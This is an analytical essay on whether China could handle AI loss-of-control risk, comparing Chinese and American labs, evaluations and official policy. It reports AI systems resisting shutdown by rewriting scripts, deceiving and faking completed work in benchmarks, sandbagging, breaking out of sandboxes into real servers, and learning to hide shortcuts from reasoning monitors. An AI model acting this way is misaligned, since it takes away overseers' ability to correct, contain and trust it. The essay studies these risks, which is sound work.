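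Concordia AI's 2026 report found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not with every model, Cognitive Revolution reports. SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6% of 857 releases since 2021, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. This figure is far lower, but it counts releases rather than companies. A company that released one model with a report and forty without would raise Concordia AI's figure and lower SemiAnalysis's.

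Practice changed noticeably in the autumn of 2026, after FLI had gathered its evidence. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists steps by five companies:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek paid an outside group to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
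- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and then released the weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and did not release the weights of the most powerful version.

These steps are real sacrifices for companies that compete on capability and openness, but most of them concern misuse. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. A model that knows little about hacking is less dangerous and would also have more trouble breaking out of its developer's computers. But limiting this knowledge would not stop a model from hiding things from its developer if it had learned to do so.

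DeepSeek's test bears more directly on alignment. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, for a fee that did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek, which paid the fee, could not change or veto the findings, and some were embarrassing. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 40% of the relevant cases, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down when run without added safeguards. The researchers cautioned that this happened in scripted tests, not in real use.

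AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. The latest model could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow instructions to deceive during long tasks.

The main problem with the DeepSeek assessment is its timing, because a test can change the decision to release a model only if the company runs it before release. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 13 August, and Concordia AI published its results in late November, when the weights were already public. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic's final round of safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year used the same version it then released.

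Labenz also said on Cognitive Revolution that established firms such as Alibaba and Tencent seemed to him more inclined to do safety work than start-ups, which are racing to stay relevant. The large firms have profitable businesses to protect and can afford the staff. FLI's scores don't show this pattern, since Z.ai, a start-up, scores about the same as Alibaba. If Labenz is right, however, the effect of a Chinese lead on safety would depend partly on whether an established firm or a start-up held it.

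### Safeguards and alignment

Tests of finished models allow a comparison of the two countries that doesn't depend on what companies say about themselves. But much of the testing measures whether an outsider can get a model to do harm, which is different from whether the model is aligned. A model may refuse every request for help with a virus and still be misaligned, or it may help anybody with anything because its developer intended it to.

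American models have stronger safeguards against misuse than Chinese models. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found that the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to bypass with prompts, followed by those on Google's and xAI's models, and then those on Chinese models. A state-affiliated think tank in China tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. Some of the difference between American and Chinese models may arise because Chinese companies often add a separate monitor, which can delete an answer while the user is still reading it, and tests of the weights alone don't include it. Testing the weights alone is correct for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the monitor.

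Concordia AI's risk monitor is more relevant to alignment because it tracks loss of control, among other dangers. It scores 47 frontier models on capability and safety. Closed models, which are mostly American, sit on or slightly above Zhou's 45-degree line, while open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, is thus reporting openly in Chinese that Chinese models tend to be less safe for their level of capability. The scores combine many tests, and Labenz had not checked how a given score relates to a model's behaviour.

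The monitor's results over time are worrying for both countries. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reported in 2025 that the highest risk score for loss of control had risen by 50% in a year, a larger rise than for biological, chemical or cyber risks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept low risk scores throughout. In May 2026 Concordia AI said of its latest results that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold, though part of the rise may be due to the new version of the platform it launched in July.

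### Which models deceive

Hiding a learned goal that its developer did not intend would be the most dangerous thing a model could do. Several research teams tested models from both countries for deception in 2026. Each team used different test situations and a different definition of deception, so the percentages can't be compared across rows.

| Test | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
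| A game with several AI players | GPT-5.6 Terra 6%, GPT-5.6 Luna 49%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90% | GLM-5.2 78% |
| Software work, "active" deception | GPT-5.5 2.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 3%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 91% | Between these extremes |
| Software work, "passive" deception | Claude Opus 4.8 0%, GPT-5.5 44% | Kimi K2.6 99% |
| Agents using tools under pressure | Claude Opus 5 none, GPT-6 Astra few cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro the most | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash few cases |

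The game comes from *Four Bridges* (2026), which ran each model 49 times. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 44 runs and GLM-5.2 in 38, but with so few runs the difference could be chance. The three OpenAI models belong to the same generation, yet their deception rates differ by up to 84 percentage points. Someone who tested only Terra against GLM-5.2 would conclude that American models are far more honest, even though Sol deceived slightly more often than GLM-5.2.

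*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), the source of the software results, also found that GPT-5.5 rarely deceived in the active tasks but did so in nearly half of the passive ones. In *AgentDecept* (2026), the deception often consisted of falsely claiming to have finished a job. A light version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, asked to handle some Amazon returns, got only errors, then made up tool outputs and return numbers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception in *AgentDecept*.

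Anthropic's models did well wherever these teams tested them, which fits the company's top grade from FLI. Google's did badly in two tests, although FLI ranks Google DeepMind third. DeepSeek seems to have improved. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), its older R1 model gave deceptive answers in 52% to 55% of cases on one set of questions, while V4.1-Flash did so in about 5%. On a second set, the rate fell from over 60% to between 26% and 31%. A Chinese lab can therefore make a model much more honest, at least on such questions, within a couple of years and without leading in AI.

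These results are a poor guide to very capable systems. A low score can mean that a model is honest or that it has recognised the test. In 96% of cases in one British government evaluation, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that someone might be testing its alignment (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A less capable model might also look safe because it can't carry out an elaborate plan. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) included a small Qwen model in its tests because warning signs were expected mainly in models capable of complex plans. These effects could make Chinese models a few months behind the frontier look better or worse, so even a fair test today wouldn't show how a Chinese model would behave if it were the most capable in the world.

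### Care and failure in American labs

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). On 20 September it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed this work on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

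OpenAI paused in September after a model got access that the company had not meant it to have. Stopping was what a careful company would do, even though a pause during a race gives rivals time to gain ground. OpenAI lost 11 days and was still level with Anthropic in October, so a short pause evidently need not make a company fall behind. But OpenAI paused only after the failure, and the pause was long enough to repair the containment, not to solve alignment.

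Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to this reasoning, which taught the model not to mention them. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Any developer could make this mistake, and Chinese developers can now avoid it by reading Google's account.

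Anthropic publishes assessments of how dangerous its models are, and it rated the risk of high-stakes unsafe behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it added that the model often suspected it was being tested, which made its real behaviour harder to predict. Since dropping its pledge on safeguards, the company has measured the danger more carefully but made weaker commitments about how it will respond.

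Labenz said that what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have reportedly done would be a felony if a person had done it. No similar series of incidents has been reported at Chinese labs. That could mean their models are better behaved or less capable, or that fewer people are looking for such incidents.

FLI gave the three Chinese companies D or D- for sharing information, so a lack of reported incidents from them is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab each have ten serious incidents in a year. If the American lab notices eight and publishes six, while the Chinese lab notices three and publishes none, a newspaper reader would conclude that the Chinese lab was safer. There are a few new sources of information, such as the descriptions of risks that Z.ai and MiniMax had to give investors when they went public, which AI Safety in China called a new channel of visibility.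 But a prospectus describes the risks that lawyers expect, and it won't mention a strange result from a recent training run.

American practice is therefore better mainly because the labs look harder for risks and tell outsiders more of what they find. It is much less certain that they would delay a dangerous model. Thorbecke writes that employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

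### What a follower can borrow

Chorzempa said that Chinese labs expect to build on American alignment work, which fits what Labenz saw. One large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and reports on them. Researchers in Beijing cite Western work on their slides. Building on this work is sensible for a company that is behind, and it is one reason Chinese labs can get by with smaller safety teams.

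Chinese start-ups also benefit from the public's experience with other labs' models. Labenz compares them to Meta a few years ago, when it gave away models that were about a year behind the frontier. Meta could reason that the public had already spent a year trying to misuse OpenAI's models of the same ability, so anything terrible at that level would probably have happened already. A lab three months behind can make a weaker version of this argument, but a lab at the frontier can't make it.

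If a Chinese lab took the lead, most of the borrowed research would still be available. American researchers could work on models only slightly weaker than the leader's, and methods that worked on those models would have a fair chance of working on the leader's.

A Chinese leader would have no lab ahead of it to warn it about faults that appear only at a higher level of capability, so it would have to find them with its own staff before release. Google's training error became public because Google was looking for such errors and chose to report them. The results of an outside test of DeepSeek's model came out about three and a half months after the model's release. If DeepSeek had been leading by the 93 days that Raschka measured, its rivals would have matched the model before then.

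A lead would also give Chinese labs new reasons to do this work themselves. Their safety practice improved in the same autumn that Kimi came within two months of the frontier, as Zhou's 45-degree line would predict, although pressure from foreign debates and Chinese officials may also explain this. But if one very good model put a Chinese start-up in front next spring, safety practice would have little time to improve further, and the start-up would be relying on American labs to find dangers that only its own model could produce.

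## Whether China's leaders would recognise and act on a loss of control

A start-up that found a danger in its own model might release the model anyway, so someone more powerful might have to step in. If Shih is right that the party moves against anything that might challenge its rule, the party would probably do so. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) similarly describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve party control.

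China's leaders would need more than a motive to stop a dangerous system. They would also have to believe that AI can escape human control, find out that a particular system might be about to do so, and give an order that worked. There is good evidence that they have heard of the general danger, but much less evidence that they would hear about a particular model in time.

### One word for safety and security

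The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against attackers). "AI *anquan*" can refer to preventing a model from deceiving its developer, a spy from stealing the model, or a chatbot from criticising the party.

This matters when foreigners read Chinese promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed commitments whose English version uses the phrase "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers took the commitments as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers were worried about the same disasters. China Media Project, a research group, compared the commitments with technical standards that ten of the 17 companies helped write and that were published three months later.

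Under those standards, a developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. One of the bodies behind the standards helped write a set of sample questions that treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. When China Media Project asked one of Z.ai's models about Taiwan's democratisation, the model replied that no such process existed.

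A model could give the approved answer to all 2,000 questions and still alter its own logs. Its developer could then truthfully report that the model had passed its *anquan* tests, and an official might see no reason to ask anything else.

The ambiguity can also help. A scientist worried about misaligned AI can present it as another threat to *anquan*, which the party already takes very seriously, without having to persuade the party to care about something new. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the term has begun to cover concerns raised abroad, including the risk of human extinction. Official documents since 2024 support this, though they usually list the danger from AI systems alongside or below the danger from people who use them.

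### What officials have written

As early as September 2024, the standards committee TC260 warned in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A year later, the committee added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

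China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 put AI incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. That year Xi also called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Officials have to prepare for what an emergency plan lists, and Chinese emergency law covers prevention as well as rescue. But an AI security incident could be a model escaping human control, a data leak or a flood of forged videos, and the listing doesn't show which of these officials had in mind. It also doesn't give laboratories a test to run.

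In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT gave loss of control "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very great, was unlikely to happen soon. Data leaks by chatbots got medium priority. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

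A ranking like this can badly understate a rare disaster. If a data leak is 90% likely and does one unit of harm, while a loss of control is 1% likely and does 10,000 units, the expected harm from the loss of control is more than a hundred times greater. CAICT's reasoning makes some sense, since a regulator with few staff should deal with what is already going wrong, but it works only if the regulator can raise the priority of loss of control before it happens.

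CAICT has no power over companies, but its views are unlikely to be confined to one office. The four people who wrote the report came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI, a translation newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. But CAICT's attention to loss of control has been inconsistent. Its safety benchmark covered models' "appeal for power" in April 2024, but a year later CAICT published results only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. It did not add deception and loss of control until February 2026.

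Officials became more specific in 2026. In May the CAC and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk in guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. In July Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control".

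That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), a commentary on the website of the party journal *Qiushi*, compared the models to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. It added that they had acted without malice, removing whatever stood between them and their goal. This is close to how Western alignment researchers explain the danger.

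The commentary called loss of control a real risk but blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and inattention to safety. Chinese officials may find the danger easier to accept as an American failing. If China led, the first such incident might happen in Beijing, and officials would have to admit that a Chinese company had caused it.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September shows how the security services see AI. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists its six headings as political security, cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign monopolies on technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. Loss of control isn't one of them, although Chen touches on opaque algorithms and on who is responsible for automated decisions. Catherine Thorbecke concluded in a Straits Times opinion column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026),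 that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart.

Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen's essay appeared in the CAC's own journal. The essay is not a law or an order, but officials are likely to take it as a guide to what Chen's ministry wants to hear about. In the translation on Cowhig's blog (Cowhig, 2026, *2026*), Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

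TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published the next day, is far closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. It warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and says people should watch whether they will still be able to foresee and control its pace and direction. A separate box describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose or concealed their actions when they noticed a test, and broke into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 adds that such behaviour casts doubt on whether safety tests work at all. An official who had read this would understand why three altered logs might be a warning sign.

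In the same document, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls on technology among the risks to AI *anquan*. Companies don't have to follow the framework, but in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a yardstick regulators can hold companies to.

In mid-November, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* did not call for slower development, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Even so, it gives officials who are worried about a model some political cover, because they can quote the party's own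 theory journal.

| Date | Statement | Issued by | Loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | Central authorities | Possibly covered, as an AI incident | Guides officials, not labs |
| November 2025 | CAICT report | Industry ministry's think tank | Medium-to-low priority | None |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on agents | CAC and other agencies | A named risk | Guidelines for developers |
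| September 2026 | Chen's essay | Minister of state security | Not among six headings | None, but a signal to officials |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Described in detail | Voluntary, but a yardstick |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* article | Party's theory journal | A threat to human survival | None, but high political standing |

In two years, Chinese official texts went from not ruling out loss of control as a distant possibility to describing recent examples of it. None of these texts requires companies to test unreleased models for deception or to report the results. Recognition of the risk may also be incomplete. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to expect AI as capable as people, but not yet AI far more capable than them.

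Much of what Chinese officials know about loss of control also seems to come from American companies. TC260 attributes its examples of models resisting shutdown and concealing their behaviour to industry reports, and its example of a break-in closely resembles OpenAI's example. If China led, its officials would no longer get such warnings first from abroad and would need their own way of learning about this behaviour.

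### An institute that does not test models

Britain and the United States created government institutes to test advanced models. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The association lists Tsinghua's phone number and address as its own.

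The Association's main job is to represent China in discussions abroad, and it also advises the government. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it was set up to test models itself. Some of its members test models, but the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear, and membership did not give them the right to enter a company's lab. The Association's leaders say credibly that the government supports it, but outsiders don't know exactly how it is related to the government.

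The Association's people may be more useful than its structure. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Several of its experts have publicly expressed worry about catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues think the group may have influenced a speech by Xi, but that the government backed the group mostly because China wanted a seat at international meetings.

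A body with this membership could persuade leaders that loss of control deserves attention, and the official texts of 2026 suggest that someone has already persuaded them. But the body is not in a good position to discover that a company's model has begun to deceive its developers.

### From an engineer to Xi

Suppose the altered logs turn up at a leading start-up in Beijing, from a model the company uses only for its own research. The engineer who finds them tells a team leader, who has a deadline and can reasonably call three cases in two thousand a software fault. If the team leader takes them seriously, the company's executives must decide whether to tell anyone outside. They have investors to reassure and an American rival a few weeks behind, and no rule clearly obliges them to report a strange result from an unreleased model.

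If people at an AI company want to report a loss of control, they have to choose whom to tell. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) mostly regulates services for the public, the industry ministry wants factories to adopt AI quickly, and the city government may own shares in the company. An official at any of these bodies would have to understand the problem and then give a superior bad news about a national champion. Provincial officials hid accidental deaths when the numbers threatened their promotion, and an altered log is much easier to hide than a death.

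A warning may also weaken as officials pass it up, even if none of them lies. "The model is concealing what it does" could become "the company is investigating irregular records" in one report and "the company is improving its monitoring" in the next. If the warning did reach the small groups where Xi makes decisions, the chance that he would act on it would still depend on whether he had already declared the model a triumph.

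A warning could skip several layers of officials if it went through scholars. Singer and colleagues write that academics are often a main channel for policy ideas in China and advise senior leaders. An engineer who had studied at Tsinghua could call a former professor, who might know someone with access to the State Council. This would work better for an idea than for an emergency, because a professor needs no inside knowledge to explain that models may deceive people, but can't check a company's logs. The engineer might also be breaking a confidentiality agreement, or the law on state secrets if the government had taken charge of the project.

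Chinese scientists can talk publicly about the general danger. At a Beijing forum in July 2026, Yi Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). But if a scientist accused a named Chinese company of building an AI that could do this during a race with America, censors could remove the accusation within minutes.

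The more people a warning has to pass through, the less likely it is to reach China's leaders intact, even if most of those people are conscientious. To use invented figures, if a warning has to pass through five people and each has an 80% chance of passing it on intact, it has a 33% chance of arriving intact. A second, equally reliable route would raise the chance that at least one warning arrives intact to 55%. This assumes that the routes fail independently, but two routes through the same party-state would probably fail together more often than that. Beijing could still gain a good deal by giving engineers at the few leading labs a direct line to the central government.

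### What happened in Wuhan and Shenzhen

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China's government built a computer system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to national health officials, so that local officials could not cover up an outbreak. When patients with an unknown pneumonia, later named COVID-19, appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials instead of reporting the cases through the system at once.

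On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat that patients had an illness resembling SARS. Four days later the police made Li sign a statement admitting to spreading falsehoods. National officials had learned of the outbreak by then. But the Associated Press later reported, based on internal documents, that on 14 January the head of the National Health Commission was still describing the danger to provincial officials only in private. The government confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Three days later it locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million.

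Three weeks passed between Li's message and a public admission, and three days later China imposed one of the largest quarantines in history. The party had the power to act long before it did. Officials in Wuhan caused part of the delay by suppressing the warning, but leaders in Beijing were responsible for the last week or so, when they already knew the situation was serious.

The comparison with AI isn't exact. Officials in January 2020 faced real uncertainty about a new virus, and other governments with more warning also reacted late. But a virus produces patients, whom doctors anywhere can examine, while the only evidence that a model was hiding its behaviour might be on one company's computers. An AI system about to escape might also leave less than three weeks to respond.

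The government reacted faster to He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen who announced in November 2018 that twins had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. Within days the science ministry ordered the work to stop. A court sentenced him to three years in prison at the end of 2019, and China later made such experiments a crime. Edited embryos did not threaten the party's rule, so this case suggests Beijing will also move quickly against a scientific danger that isn't political.

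By the time officials acted, however, the twins had been born, an American magazine had exposed the project, and the scientist had promoted it in an online video, causing a worldwide outcry. A reckless AI company would have no reason to advertise what it was doing, and stopping it after the harm was done might be useless.

Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), says Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. If the system were still inside a known data centre, a government that controls the power grid and doesn't wait for a judge could shut it down within minutes. But a blackout in China would not contain the system if copies had already reached computers abroad or the company had published the weights.

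Detaining the people responsible could also discourage reporting. An engineer who expects the police to arrest everyone connected with a dangerous model has a strong reason to blame the altered logs on a software fault. Aviation regulators in many countries protect pilots who report their own mistakes for this reason. Beijing could do the same for AI labs, but it would have to convince engineers that the protection would hold even if their report embarrassed somebody powerful.

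Some Chinese scholars want the law to provide for such an emergency. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the State Council explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of high-risk AI under strict conditions, AI Safety in China reported. The conditions would be more useful than the power itself, since the party could surely close a lab without such a law. Officials could use them to judge whether they had enough evidence to ask for a halt. The government first announced plans for a general AI law in 2023 and then did little to advance them, though a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that research on broader legislation was speeding up.

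### How climate change became China's own problem

The party can also come to take a slow, technical danger seriously. Chan traces how this happened with climate change. China helped found the United Nations' climate science panel in 1988 but spent the next two decades resisting binding limits on its emissions. Its factories were short of electricity, with peak demand often 10 to 20% above supply. In 2007 President Hu Jintao argued that rich countries should cut emissions first because developing countries had to prioritise growth. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a Western plot to hold China back, and Beijing later viewed Amodei's call for slower AI development with similar suspicion.

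Chan thinks the turning point on climate was a four-year Chinese government study involving twelve agencies. The study, published in 2006, found that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. After that, acting on climate change no longer meant asking leaders to make a sacrifice for foreigners. In 2011 they put clean technology at the centre of the five-year plan, and public denial of climate change faded, perhaps with the help of censors.

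The equivalent for AI would be a Chinese investigation that found a serious loss-of-control problem in a Chinese model. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek was a small step in that direction. The model would not have to be superintelligent. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers can take large-scale AI risks more seriously without believing that superintelligence is near.

Two differences make the comparison less encouraging. The first is that China profited from cutting emissions, which created huge industries in solar panels, batteries and electric cars and reduced its dependence on imported oil and gas. Chan is right that these benefits can't be the whole explanation, because China is also trying to use less coal, which it has plenty of. But they must have made the policy much easier to adopt. Alignment has some commercial value, since customers want AI they can trust, but delaying a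 leading model for three months mostly helps competitors.

China's leaders may also have less time to respond to AI than they had with climate change. They had 23 years between the founding of the climate panel and the 2011 plan, and they could see the damage accumulate. Official language on AI has moved faster, with only 26 months between TC260's first framework and *Qiushi*'s warning. That is a promising start if very capable AI is ten years away, but if a Chinese start-up takes the lead next year, Beijing will have got no further than publishing warnings.

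### Washington in 2026

The American government's record is erratic. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in early November that Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The next day he announced joint guardrails with Xi, and jacquesthibs quotes Trump as saying that superintelligence "may be too super".

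Xi's statements have been steadier and show more concern about human control. They matter somewhat, because Chinese officials follow his lead. They are weaker evidence of what Xi would do, since Beijing has not limited how fast its own companies may advance.

Neither country has a national law that requires developers to prove that an advanced model is under control before they use it. By early December, Transformer had counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. California and New York require large developers to publish safety policies, and California protects employees who report serious dangers. The federal government also has a testing centre, though the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name.

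The United States still has far more ways for a warning to get out than China does, and companies disclose some incidents themselves, as OpenAI did in July. If the president ignored the warning, a state government, a judge or the company's own board could still act on it, and OpenAI stopped its frontier training in September without an order from Washington. In China, no one else could act on a warning that Xi rejected.

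Foreign testers can partly make up for China's lack of such routes. In August Britain's AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the barriers of its test environment, and newspapers around the world reported it. But foreigners can test only what a company releases or lets them use, so they could not test a model that a leading Chinese lab kept for its own research.

China's leaders may be less likely than people with power in the United States to hear a warning, but more likely to act on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China has one official route that delivers a warning 33% of the time, and that leaders who hear it stop the AI system 70% of the time. They would then stop it in 23% of cases. Suppose the United States has four such routes, so that a warning gets through 80% of the time, but someone with power acts on it only 30% of the time. The United States would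 then stop the system in 24% of cases. A second, equally good route would raise China's figure to 39%, while a law that doubled the American chance of action would raise the US figure to 48%.
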